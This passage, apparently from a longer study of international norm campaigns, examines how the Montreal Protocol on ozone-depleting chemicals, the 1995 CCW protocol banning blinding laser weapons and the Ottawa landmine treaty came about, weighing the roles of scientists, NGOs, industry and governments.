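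The ozone hole made depletion visible, and Sunstein credits it with transforming the politics. Its cause was still uncertain when governments agreed to cuts in Montreal in September 1987. Farman's team had suggested a connection with CFCs, but Rowland wrote that month that scientists were still investigating the chemistry. A NASA panel confirmed CFCs as the main cause in 1988. In agreeing to the cuts, governments relied largely on the older forecast of gradual worldwide loss, which a major international assessment had supported in 1986.

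### Industry and the White House

In 1974 an executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the ozone hypothesis was "purely speculative". By 1986 the company supported an international freeze on emissions. According to the NRDC, the head of the American industry's trade association also called for limits on growth that year, saying he could no longer defend the old position to his children at the dinner table.

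Sunstein finds the reasons unclear but lists several plausible ones. Companies had made progress with substitutes, and CFCs earned little profit and brought bad publicity. American firms also expected to outcompete their rivals in selling replacements. European officials suspected that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) argues that companies were central because the problem had a technical solution, and that accounts in which governments simply force innovation leave too much out. The lawsuit fits this explanation well, because a company that expects controls at home has good reason to want them abroad. DuPont warned that without broad participation, production would move to countries outside the treaty.

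At a conference in 1986, Doniger proposed going well beyond a freeze by ending CFC production worldwide in ten years, with an 85% cut in the first five. When formal talks on a protocol began that December, the State Department and the EPA sought a reduction of about 95%, close to what the NRDC wanted. Other departments, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, then tried to reopen the decision. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, reported that a cabinet-level meeting in May 1987 had failed to resolve "deep agency divisions" (Benedick (1987), in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*).

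Declassified papers (National Security Archive, 2024) show that in May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported.

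Doniger considers a leak the turning point. Hodel had suggested relying on "personal protection", meaning hats and sunglasses. Doniger told the press, and the "Ray-Ban Plan" made Hodel a laughing stock. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* also says that a newspaper cartoon about the plan probably influenced the president. The Archive points to the economists' figures, the efforts of Secretary of State George Shultz and the weakness of conservatives during the Iran-Contra scandal, but calls Reagan's change of mind "something of a mystery". The leak certainly made Hodel's alternative harder to defend, but these papers don't establish whether it changed the outcome.

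### How the treaty works

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a separate agreement under the Vienna Convention, on 16 September 1987. This two-step design let states first accept, with little commitment, that there was a problem worth studying, and then negotiate specific duties within an existing structure.

The protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their use of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The halving was a compromise between the American proposal and the freeze that the Europeans preferred. Negotiators did not have to get the number exactly right because, under the treaty, expert panels review the evidence at least every four years and governments can then tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list. If efforts to reach consensus fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the change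 binds every member without new ratification.

Members must also restrict trade in CFCs with non-members. Otherwise a producer could move its factory to a non-member country and sell to everyone else, a problem economists call leakage. The restrictions also make staying out less attractive, because a non-member loses suppliers and customers.

Poorer countries had a strong argument against equal treatment, since, as India and China pointed out, countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90% of the CFCs. Article 5 therefore let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years and then gave them ten more to halve it. That did not settle who would pay for the substitutes. In London in 1990 the members created a fund, paid for by industrialised countries, to cover the extra costs. They also agreed to end CFC use altogether, by 2000 in industrialised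 countries and by 2010 in developing ones. By then the European Community wanted a firm timetable, and ICI had seen that it could make money from replacements. The ozone layer is now on course to recover.

The NRDC had pressed for a complete phase-out since 1986 and attended the talks as an observer. It got half of what it wanted at Montreal and most of the rest at London. By its own account, it also helped to save the fund. When the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, told American negotiators to withdraw their support, Doniger alerted two newspapers and the administration backed down. Doniger adds that China and India joined as a result. The fund was clearly important to both countries, but the NRDC is not a neutral source on its own role.

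### Who deserves the credit?

Sunstein and the economist Scott Barrett, on whose work he draws, emphasise national interest. The treaty was an extraordinary bargain for the United States, according to the EPA estimates that Sunstein reproduces from Barrett:

| United States only, billions of 1985 dollars | All parties carry out the protocol | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
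| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, but it still needed other countries to cut theirs to protect the ozone layer in the long run. The same analysis predicted that by 2100 the ozone layer would shrink by 50% without controls, by 49% if the United States acted alone, and by 1.2% under the agreement.

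The exact numbers deserve little trust. They include skin cancer deaths up to 2165, they depend on giving considerable weight to people not yet born, and the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good, as Sunstein acknowledges. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 reprint of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis itself as unreliable. But the estimated benefits were about 170 times the costs, so the estimates could have been wrong by a wide margin without changing the conclusion.

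Timing is a more serious problem for this explanation. The State Department and the EPA were already seeking cuts of about 95% when the White House economists produced their analysis. The analysis can help explain why the American position survived the summer of 1987, but not where it came from. CFCs were just as dangerous in 1982, when American officials regretted the aerosol ban, so someone must have changed the government's understanding of its interests after that.

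The political scientist Peter Haas credits an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and what to do about it. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) argues that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. But Haas defines the group so broadly that it includes people conducting the negotiations, which makes the experts' influence hard to separate from the government's. His list of members, which appears in UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Rowland, Molina and Farman, but also Benedick and John Negroponte, Benedick's superior at the State Department.

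According to Sunstein, Edward Parson's history of the ozone negotiations describes how formal scientific assessments reduced a scattered and disputed literature to conclusions most people accepted as authoritative. The 1986 assessment by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, which forecast large ozone losses if CFC use kept growing, was available before the decisive talks. But Parson thinks the most important reason for the 50% cut was that American officials took an "extreme negotiating position" and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad. Benedick's book also stresses American leadership and gives Shultz much of the credit for preventing a reversal. The declassified papers largely support Benedick's account, although as a chief negotiator he might be expected to think diplomacy mattered.

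These explanations are more compatible than the debate between them suggests. Officials learned from the assessments how large the danger was, and the economists compared it with the cost of controls. Diplomats then defended the result against their colleagues and the Europeans. The NRDC's lawsuit came before most of this and put the EPA's review on a deadline that a court could enforce. The agency might have acted anyway, since some of its staff wanted to and the United States had begun to support international controls in 1983, a year before the suit. Without the suit, though, the agency could have delayed more easily, and industry would have had less reason to fear controls that applied only in the United States.

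Domestic litigation and science therefore seem to have done more than any international campaign to bring ozone depletion to the United Nations. The NRDC could sue its own government, which then put pressure on others, so it did not need the foreign allies that groups rely on in Keck and Sikkink's boomerang pattern. It had few counterparts to work with in Europe, where most of the public was indifferent and the producers had influence with ministers. The best records of the period are American, and several come from the NRDC itself, so they may understate what groups in Canada, Scandinavia and elsewhere did to win their own governments' support.

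## How were blinding laser weapons banned before armies used them?

Two governments drew the ICRC's attention to blinding lasers, and the ICRC then gathered medical evidence and took it to other governments. Few people outside a small group of diplomats, doctors and military officers followed the matter, but in October 1995 the members of the CCW agreed to ban the weapons in a new Protocol IV. The protocol has become the usual example of a preventive ban.

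### What the weapons did

Armies have used lasers since the mid-1960s, first to measure the distance to a target and later also to guide bombs and missiles. In a laser weapon, the beam itself does the damage. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, explains that the eye is so vulnerable because it focuses visible and near-infrared light onto the retina, where even a low-energy beam can cause a burn in a fraction of a second. Binoculars make the injury worse by gathering more light. The beam is silent, and a weapon that fires at several wavelengths can defeat protective goggles.

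Commanders had practical reasons to want laser weapons. Tanks and helicopters depend on optical sights and sensors, which a laser can disable at the speed of light without ammunition. US Army studies in the early 1980s called lasers "highly effective force multipliers". But the effect depends on the target, according to Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). If a soldier is watching a camera feed, the laser overloads the camera, but if the soldier is looking through binoculars or a gunsight, the beam passes through the glass and into the eye.

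The most advanced American model was the Laser Countermeasure System, which weighed 42 pounds and fitted onto an M-16 rifle. Officially, it was for finding and disrupting optical devices. Army lawyers acknowledged that it might permanently blind anyone using such a device within 1,000 metres of the laser.

### Too futuristic to ban

According to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995), Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. Government experts discussed the idea at ICRC conferences in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976, but they grouped lasers with other "future weapons", and some thought nobody would develop them soon. But in 1975 and 1976 the US Army hired two companies to develop laser weapons for attack helicopters. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) argues that the "future weapons" label made lasers seem less urgent than napalm, which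 had already done terrible harm. When states adopted the CCW in 1980, none of its three original protocols covered lasers.

Sweden tried again in 1986, this time with Switzerland, at an international conference of governments and Red Cross societies. Doswald-Beck (1996), a senior ICRC lawyer who took part in much of the later diplomacy, describes the attempt in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The two governments proposed a resolution treating the use of lasers against people as illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought the subject was science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden then raised lasers in the First Committee in 1986 and 1987 and at two disarmament meetings in 1988, without success.

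These failures weakened the legal case against the weapons. In September 1988 a US Army memorandum, reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, cited Sweden's failure to win support as evidence that anti-personnel lasers were lawful. The Army's lawyers reasoned that nobody would need a new rule against the weapons if they were already illegal.

### The medical evidence

The ICRC searched military journals for signs of the weapons, found several, and held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The first, in June 1989, was a general survey. At the second, laser and eye specialists studied the injuries in detail, and at the third, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds. At the last, in April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, considered the law.

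The main legal argument relied on the rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which protects soldiers as well as civilians. This argument was hard to campaign on. Lasers are precise, so the ICRC could not argue that they killed civilians indiscriminately, and Doswald-Beck found that many officials struggled to accept any limit on the harm an army could do to enemy soldiers in battle. Defenders of the weapons also said that blinding people was better than killing them.

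The ICRC could use medical evidence to answer the argument that lasers were more humane than bullets. Conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they wound, as Peters reports from the expert meetings, and roughly half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. Soldiers blinded by a laser would never return, because surgeons could not repair the retina and no artificial eye could restore sight. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) added that armies were not developing lasers as a humane substitute for bullets, because they would probably shoot the soldiers they had blinded.

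The ICRC and its allies also appealed to fear. Most people can imagine losing their sight, and a military psychologist quoted in an ICRC report said that soldiers particularly dread it, according to Inter Press Service. An invisible weapon seemed likely to increase combat stress even among soldiers it never hit. The third argument was that governments would have to pay for the rehabilitation and care of blinded veterans. At the first expert meeting, the lawyer Christopher Greenwood said that such social costs seemed to fall outside the legal concept of injury but could still influence states deciding whether to make a new law.

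Officials at the 1991 meeting disagreed about whether existing law already banned blinding, but the great majority favoured a new CCW protocol. The ICRC could therefore ask governments for a ban without first persuading them that blinding caused unnecessary suffering.

### Persuading governments

In February 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW and tighten its rules on landmines. Doswald-Beck says that only persistent pressure from Sweden left room for any new protocol. At a preparatory meeting in August 1994, twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke about lasers supported a ban on using them to blind. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but the conference was likely to work by consensus, so a single objection could block it.

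Much of the persuasion took place in private. ICRC delegates visited ministries, and national Red Cross societies approached politicians. The ICRC had sent the full findings of its expert meetings to every state, and in September 1994 it added an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Medical and veterans' associations, including the World Medical Association and the American Blinded Veterans Association, joined the appeal.

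Blinding laser weapons received some press coverage, but there was no mass campaign against them. The European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity called for a ban in June 1995, in resolutions that also dealt with landmines, a much better-known problem. Human Rights Watch published its first report on the weapons in May 1995, four months after the 25 countries had declared their support. Carpenter's gatekeeper theory fits the ICRC's role, but Human Rights Watch, the second gatekeeper, became involved too late to explain why most governments came to support a ban.

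### The American reversal

Human Rights Watch had more influence in Washington. Its May report identified ten American laser weapon programmes, most of them unknown to the public and to much of Congress. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had already urged President Clinton to support a ban. He had replied in February that the subject would divert attention from landmines, although all three were leading the effort against landmines. According to Doswald-Beck, the report, the press coverage and further contacts by the ICRC prompted a high-level Pentagon review. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry.

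That spring, the Chinese arms company Norinco also helped unintentionally by advertising a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Governments that had thought blinding lasers were a distant possibility could now see that one was for sale.

On 31 August 1995 the US Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for its rifle laser. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and endorsed negotiations for a ban. He had found little enthusiasm for blinding among senior officers. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said that "whether legal or not", many people were uncomfortable with it and there were "no ascertainable military requirements". The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser on 5 October, while diplomats in Vienna were finishing the protocol banning blinding lasers.

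Lodal's explanation suggests that the medical evidence did not change the Pentagon's view of the law. But the evidence had helped to win over most other governments, which left the United States isolated, and it was the best evidence American critics had. Pressure from Congress and the Human Rights Watch report then forced a decision. Most of the detailed accounts come from people who wanted a ban: Doswald-Beck worked for the ICRC, Peters was a consultant to Human Rights Watch, and Arkin had made some of the freedom-of-information requests behind its report. They may overstate their own side's influence, but the order of events supports their accounts.

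### What Protocol IV covers

The conference spent four half-day sessions on lasers. A few of the states most concerned settled the most difficult wording among themselves on the evening of 3 October. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) has four short articles.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | No state party may use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. No party may transfer them to anyone. |
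| 2 | When using other lasers, parties must take "all feasible precautions" against causing permanent blindness, including training their forces. |
| 3 | The ban does not cover blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. |
| 4 | Permanent blindness means irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision. The threshold is sight worse than 20/200 with both eyes, which means being unable to see at 20 feet what most people can see at 200. |

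The ICRC had wanted a simpler rule that banned blinding as a method of warfare. The United States and the United Kingdom refused because they feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that governments should worry more about their soldiers becoming victims. France had understood "specifically" in Article 1 to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The ICRC persuaded delegates to state in the article that the ban covered weapons even if blinding was only one of their functions.

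The protocol still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and disable sensors. They may also use dazzlers, which are meant to impair vision only temporarily, although several experts doubted that anyone could build a laser that dazzled at long range without blinding people close to it. States may develop, produce and stockpile even the prohibited weapons. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, for which there was no time. The protocol has no inspection system.

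Lawyers disagree about whether the protocol protects people using binoculars. Arkin argued that, read literally, it protects only the naked eye. Doswald-Beck replied, in effect, that blinding someone by aiming a laser at their binoculars can hardly be "incidental", since the laser doesn't damage the binoculars. Her reading makes better sense of Article 3, but a government could still cite the words "unenhanced vision" in Article 1 to argue the opposite. In November 1995 an Army legal memorandum went further and claimed that states had not agreed that blinding an individual soldier was illegal. Leahy and Evans complained, and Perry rejected the claim the following May.

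### Does it prove that preventive bans are possible?

Protocol IV shows that states can agree by consensus to give up a weapon that is close to production. It is much weaker evidence that they would give up a weapon their commanders considered essential.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers counts as preventive because no army was known to have fielded the weapons in significant numbers, though they had seen some use. Britain put a laser sight on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it, and US military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war.

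The usual objection is that states gave up weapons they did not want. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million by 1995 without fully fielding a single system. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and its operator often cannot tell whether it has hit anything. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, a Pentagon spokesman said the rifle laser had little real value and needed a backpack so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else.

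However, officials who have just cancelled a weapon have a reason to call it useless. Five weeks before the cancellation, the Army had ordered fifty of these lasers, and it planned to buy about 2,500. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* quotes a source who blamed the cancellation on the public stigma of laser weapons. At least five American systems existed as prototypes, and the military had sent two types to the Gulf War but not used them. The weapons probably had some value, but not enough for the Pentagon's leaders to defend them once that became embarrassing.

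The narrow definition also made agreement easier, because armies could keep the lasers they relied on. In September 1995 Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had worded its new policy to protect the rifle laser. The Pentagon cancelled that weapon a month later, and Norinco reportedly withdrew its own laser weapon from sale. Both steps went further than the protocol required. By 1998, according to Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998), the United States had cancelled several laser programmes but was modifying others for use as dazzlers.

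The nature of the injury also helped advocates of the ban, because they could explain it in a sentence and people could imagine it without seeing a victim. The best-equipped militaries had reason to fear the weapon too, because their soldiers spent so much time looking through sights and binoculars. A US Marine Corps planning document warned that Marines who pointed these at an enemy now risked permanent blindness.

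## How did the landmine campaign get from stalled talks to a treaty?

The conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 had met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, but its members could not agree on that subject. Yet in December 1997, 122 governments signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or touches a tripwire. They had negotiated the ban outside the CCW, through an ad hoc treaty process that willing states set up for themselves.

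### Evidence from the field

In the 1970s, the ICRC drew attention to the fact that mines were killing and maiming civilians in developing countries. States responded in 1980 with the CCW's Protocol II, which restricted how armies could use mines. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996) notes that the protocol did not apply to civil wars, where fighters laid most mines, and gave nobody clear responsibility for removing them. By the end of 1995, only 57 states had joined the convention.

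Around 1990, as the Cold War's proxy wars wound down, aid workers in countries such as Cambodia, Afghanistan, Angola and Mozambique had to deal with the landmines that fighters had left behind. Williams (1997), in *A Global Ban on Landmines*, traced the campaign to deminers and people fitting artificial limbs, who concluded that they would never succeed unless somebody eliminated the weapon itself. The ICRC's surgeons ranked mine wounds among the most horrific they regularly saw, partly because a buried mine drives dirt and debris deep into the flesh.

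The estimates were alarming but rough. The US State Department estimated that 84 million mines lay uncleared in 64 countries, while other estimates exceeded 200 million. Mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. The UN projected that clearing the mines at current rates would take 1,100 years, but that figure depends directly on the assumed number of mines. The cost comparison was more solid. A mine cost about $3 to buy and between $200 and $1,000 to remove. In 1994, UN teams cleared about 85,000 mines while armies and rebels laid at least 2 million new ones.

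In 1991 Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published *The Coward's War*, a report on mines in Cambodia that called for a worldwide ban. Bobby Muller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Thomas Gebauer of Medico International, a German aid group, had both worked with mine victims in Cambodia and discussed leading a campaign together. Muller hired Jody Williams, an activist from Vermont, to organise it. In October 1992 these four organisations, along with Handicap International and the Mines Advisory Group, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL).

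The campaign had no central office. Its members shared one demand, an end to the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and each chose the methods that suited its own country. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, considers this loose structure a strength because no member could leave the work to a secretariat. Members relied on fax and telephone for years, did not complete the switch to email until well into 1996, and dealt with governments mostly in person, so Williams rejects the popular story that email made the campaign possible.

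Both organisations that Carpenter calls gatekeepers took part in the landmine campaign. Human Rights Watch was a founder, and the ICRC called for a total ban in February 1994, after a series of expert meetings. The head of UNICEF and the UN Secretary-General did the same within three months.

### From military tool to humanitarian emergency

The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* explains that armies used anti-personnel mines to protect their troops from an advance or to channel an enemy into their line of fire. In January 1994 the ICRC invited national military experts to discuss the weapon, and they unanimously called it legitimate and said they knew of no viable alternative. They blamed civilian casualties on irregular forces fighting civil wars.

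As long as governments treated mines as a defence question, they would listen mainly to their defence ministries. De Larrinaga and Turenne Sjolander (1998) argue in *(Re)presenting landmines from protector to enemy* that the NGOs' success in getting mines onto the international agenda depended on redefining them as a humanitarian issue.

The political scientist Richard Price gave the best-known explanation of the campaign's success in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). He describes campaigners publicising the harm, building networks across borders and demanding that governments justify the weapon in public. His most influential idea is grafting, or attaching a new norm to one that people already accept. Almost every government agreed that soldiers must distinguish between combatants and civilians. Campaigners pointed out that a mine cannot do this and stays armed long after the soldier who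 laid it has left. Williams called the mine "eternally prepared to take victims" in a 1997 speech that EU Non-Proliferation eLearning reproduces. Campaigners also compared mines with weapons that already carried a stigma. Peter Herby, an ICRC legal adviser, placed mines in the same legal tradition as exploding bullets and poison gas, and campaigners called them weapons of mass destruction "in slow motion".

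Grafting helps to explain why mines were an easier subject than blinding lasers, since most mine victims were civilians, while lasers mainly threatened soldiers. But it doesn't explain the timing, because the duty to spare civilians was just as well established in 1980, when states wrote it into Protocol II but kept their mines. By the early 1990s, however, aid workers had detailed evidence from the field, and the superpowers dominated diplomacy less.

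The record illustrates Price's point about justification. Governments had always assumed that mines were useful, and few had ever had to show it.

### The Red Cross study

The ICRC tested that assumption by commissioning a study from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had spent 34 years in the Royal Engineers and then advised the UN on mine clearance. Blagden (2004), in *Anti-personnel Landmines*, described his change of mind as "quite a conversion", since he had once taught how useful mines were. Herby and his colleague Doswald-Beck helped edit the text, and a military historian searched major military libraries for evidence.

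The study covers 26 conflicts since 1940, from the Second World War to the wars of the 1990s. Some of the cases are striking:

- **Korea, 1951–53:** UN forces considered minefields vital to their defensive positions, but Chinese troops regularly dug up the mines and reused them. Australian soldiers suffered five casualties when they walked into an unmarked Canadian minefield.
- **India and Pakistan, 1947–71:** Both armies mapped their minefields carefully and removed them soon after each war, and civilian casualties were reportedly negligible. The mines made only a marginal difference to the result.
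- **Rhodesia, 1974–80:** A minefield 359 kilometres long failed to keep out guerrillas, who breached it with shovels.
- **Namibia, 1988:** South African engineers talked their commanders out of a 30-kilometre minefield. It would have taken months to lay, and an enemy could have driven round it in about half an hour.

The ICRC study identifies no conflict in which anti-personnel mines played a major part in the outcome. Armies rarely marked or mapped them as their own doctrine required, and mines often injured the side that laid them. In February 1996 eight officers and former officers from eight countries met in Geneva and unanimously agreed that the mines' limited military usefulness was "far outweighed by the appalling humanitarian consequences". By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed the conclusions.

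The study was not neutral, since the ICRC had called for a ban two years before it came out. Its conclusion also differed sharply from that of the military experts of January 1994, who were there to represent their governments' thinking. Blagden used only public sources, which contained little about anti-personnel mines, so the lack of evidence that they worked may partly reflect a lack of records. Deciding the outcome of a war is also a severe test for any weapon, since a minefield that delays an attack by an hour could save lives without changing who wins. The study acknowledges that mines had some tactical value under demanding conditions, and mentions that American and British army studies had looked for alternatives and found no obvious ones.

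The study was still useful to campaigners because governments had almost nothing to counter it with. Senior military figures were also beginning to speak out against mines. General Alfred Gray, a former commander of the US Marine Corps, said, "We kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else."

### Moratoriums and a weak protocol

US Senator Patrick Leahy had taken up the issue of landmines before the ICBL existed. According to John English's history of the treaty in a UNODA paper (2019), Leahy met a boy in a Central American hospital who had lost the use of a leg to a mine and did not know who had laid it. In 1988 Leahy set up a fund for war victims. In December 1991, soon after Muller hired her, Williams won his office's support for the campaign. Leahy then sponsored a moratorium on US landmine exports, which President George H. W. Bush signed into law on 23 October 1992.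 The law also called on the government to seek international agreements to end the trade and further limit the use of mines.

Four months later, France requested a CCW review conference. The conference gave campaigners a date and a place to press governments, and they took 1.7 million signatures to Vienna in September 1995. They rang bells for mine victims and cornered delegates in bars. Belgium had become the first country to ban the mines at home that March, and by September, according to Williams's foreword to the UNODA paper, 14 countries supported an international ban.

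Under the CCW's consensus rule, governments that wanted to keep mines could block a ban. Many delegations argued that the mines they preferred should count as lawful. After a further session in January 1996, the members adopted an amended Protocol II on 3 May. It extended the rules to civil wars and made those who lay mines responsible for clearing them. It did not ban anti-personnel mines, although more than 40 states wanted a ban by then.

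The new text contained a loophole that worried the ICRC. It defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near it or touched it. A government could therefore escape the restrictions by claiming that a mine had some other main purpose.

### Canada's invitation

After the disappointment in Vienna, the ICBL asked governments that favoured a ban to identify themselves and meet as a group. Three meetings followed in Geneva in the first half of 1996. They were tentative at first, and some campaigners feared that governments would take over the issue to weaken the ban. At the third meeting, on the day the CCW conference ended, Canada offered to host a conference of states that supported a ban.

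Fifty governments participated fully in the Ottawa conference of 3–5 October 1996, and another 24, including Russia, India and Pakistan, came as observers. The participants declared their support for a binding treaty at the earliest possible date. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, then closed the conference by inviting everyone back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997, which left them 14 months to write it.

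Few of the diplomats had expected Axworthy to set a deadline. Even governments that sincerely wanted a ban were "horrified", according to Williams, because they had come only to plan a route to a treaty. The ICBL, the president of the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General backed Axworthy at once. The United States had joined the Ottawa declaration but would not accept a formal deadline, the Wilson Center reports.

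Axworthy later acknowledged that most governments would have preferred to stay in Geneva and work through the existing institutions. The main alternative there was the Conference on Disarmament, where any member could have blocked a negotiation. By starting a new process, Canada could work with the governments that already agreed.

A small core group of governments took over organising and steering the process. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website lists ten members: Norway, Switzerland, Ireland, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands, Canada, Mexico, South Africa and the Philippines. The group's members came from four continents and several belonged to no military alliance, so opponents could not easily dismiss the ban as a European or Canadian project.

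### What the campaign did and what Canada did

The campaign created the demand for a ban. More than 40 governments had declared their support for one before Canada called its conference, most of them after years of lobbying by national campaigns, the ICRC and Red Cross societies. The ICBL also asked these governments to form a bloc.

Axworthy set the deadline and decided to go ahead with whichever governments were willing, saying Canada would sign even if only one other country did. A campaign could not have convened a treaty conference or invited foreign ministers to sign. Canadian diplomats also had to persuade other governments that the plan was serious, and allies in Vienna, Brussels and Oslo did much of the drafting and hosting.

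The ICBL's leaders were initially wary of Canada because it belonged to NATO and was a close ally of the United States. The Canadian government announced a moratorium on the mines in January 1996, the month Axworthy took office. Brian Tomlin, in a journal issue from Carleton University (1998), describes public opposition to the existing policy as the catalyst for change. Campaigners therefore seem to have helped bring about the change in a government that later moved faster than they had asked, although Axworthy's own convictions clearly mattered too. He had studied under a prominent critic of the Vietnam War and had close ties to Canadian NGOs.

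Most of the people who tell this story took part in it. Williams coordinated the ICBL, and English was a Liberal member of parliament and Canada's special ambassador for landmines. Reassuringly, each gives the other side a good deal of credit. Williams wrote that the treaty would have remained "a utopian dream" without committed governments.

Some scholars are more sceptical. Beier and Crosby (1998) ask whether the campaigners drove the change or gave military, political and economic forces a new way to pursue old interests. Beier (2003), in *'Emailed applications are preferred'*, accepts that civil society was central to the ban but doubts that it was global, since people in the most heavily mined countries were often the least able to join a network that communicated in English over the internet. According to English's history of the campaign, by 1996 some of its money came directly from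 governments, including American funds that Leahy had steered towards it, so campaigners and states were not entirely separate.

### Writing the treaty

Austria circulated a first draft within weeks of the Ottawa conference, borrowing from the CCW talks and from the 1992 treaty banning chemical weapons. In December 1996 the General Assembly passed a resolution, proposed jointly by Canada and the United States, that urged states to "pursue vigorously" a binding ban. No country voted against it, and ten abstained. The resolution gave the process the UN's approval without placing the talks under any UN body.

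A series of meetings then turned the draft into a text most participants could accept. Maslen and Herby, who were on the ICRC's delegation in Oslo, give the fullest account in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998).

| Meeting in 1997 | Governments | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, February | 111 | Experts discussed the Austrian draft |
| Bonn, April | 121 | Experts debated how to check compliance and did not agree |
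| Brussels, June | 156 | 97 signed a declaration sending the third Austrian draft to Oslo |
| Oslo, September | More than 80 as full participants | Negotiators adopted the treaty |

Organisers also held regional meetings in cities such as Maputo, Tokyo, New Delhi and Sydney. In July the ICRC brought military and strategic analysts from Asian countries to Manila, where they accepted most of the conclusions of its 1996 study and urged their governments to join the negotiations. These meetings helped the core group reach governments that had not come to Ottawa.

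Campaigners worked on the treaty text throughout the negotiations. In Vienna, the ICRC and the ICBL asked negotiators to delete the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Opinion was about evenly divided, but Austria removed the word from its second draft in March, and the governments most active in the process came to accept the change. In Oslo, ICBL members attended the talks as observers. They wrote responses to the drafts and proposed a duty to help survivors return to social and economic life, which became part of the treaty.

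The ICRC also helped settle an argument about clearance. Austria had first proposed giving countries five years to remove mines. Some governments said this was impossible for the worst-affected countries, but an open-ended promise would have removed any urgency. The ICRC proposed a ten-year deadline that countries could apply to extend, and negotiators accepted it. The ICRC advised governments not to let a dispute over inspections delay the ban. To check compliance, the treaty relies on annual reports and allows fact-finding missions.

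Campaigners lost some arguments too. The ICBL wanted the treaty to address rebel forces explicitly, but it does not. Negotiators also allowed members to withdraw on six months' notice, though not in the middle of a war. Five eastern European members announced in 2025 that they would withdraw (Axworthy and Arbour, 2025).

### The American requests

President Clinton had supported a ban in principle, but English thinks early clashes with the military over other subjects made him reluctant to push for one. By September 1997 the United States was willing to join the Oslo negotiations if the other governments would change the treaty's text.

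The United States' main request concerned Korea, where American and South Korean troops faced a large North Korean army across a mined border. American diplomats asked for an exception for activities in support of a UN command that had concluded an armistice, which described Korea without naming it. They also wanted to keep anti-personnel mines in mixed systems, where the smaller mines stop soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines beside them. Another proposal would have exempted mines that one country stored on another's territory. Negotiators considered letting any state delay its obligations for a set period, but the United States did not think the proposed version would allow it to join soon, and they dropped the idea.

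Delegates discussed the Korean exception at length and then refused it. Their reasoning was clearest when another government asked to use mines in "exceptional circumstances" for its national security, and the other delegates thought that any such exception would undermine the whole treaty. Britain had already sought special treatment for remote land in the Falkland Islands, and Australia wanted to exempt mines that could harm only combatants. An exception for Korea would have made it hard to refuse other countries with dangerous borders.

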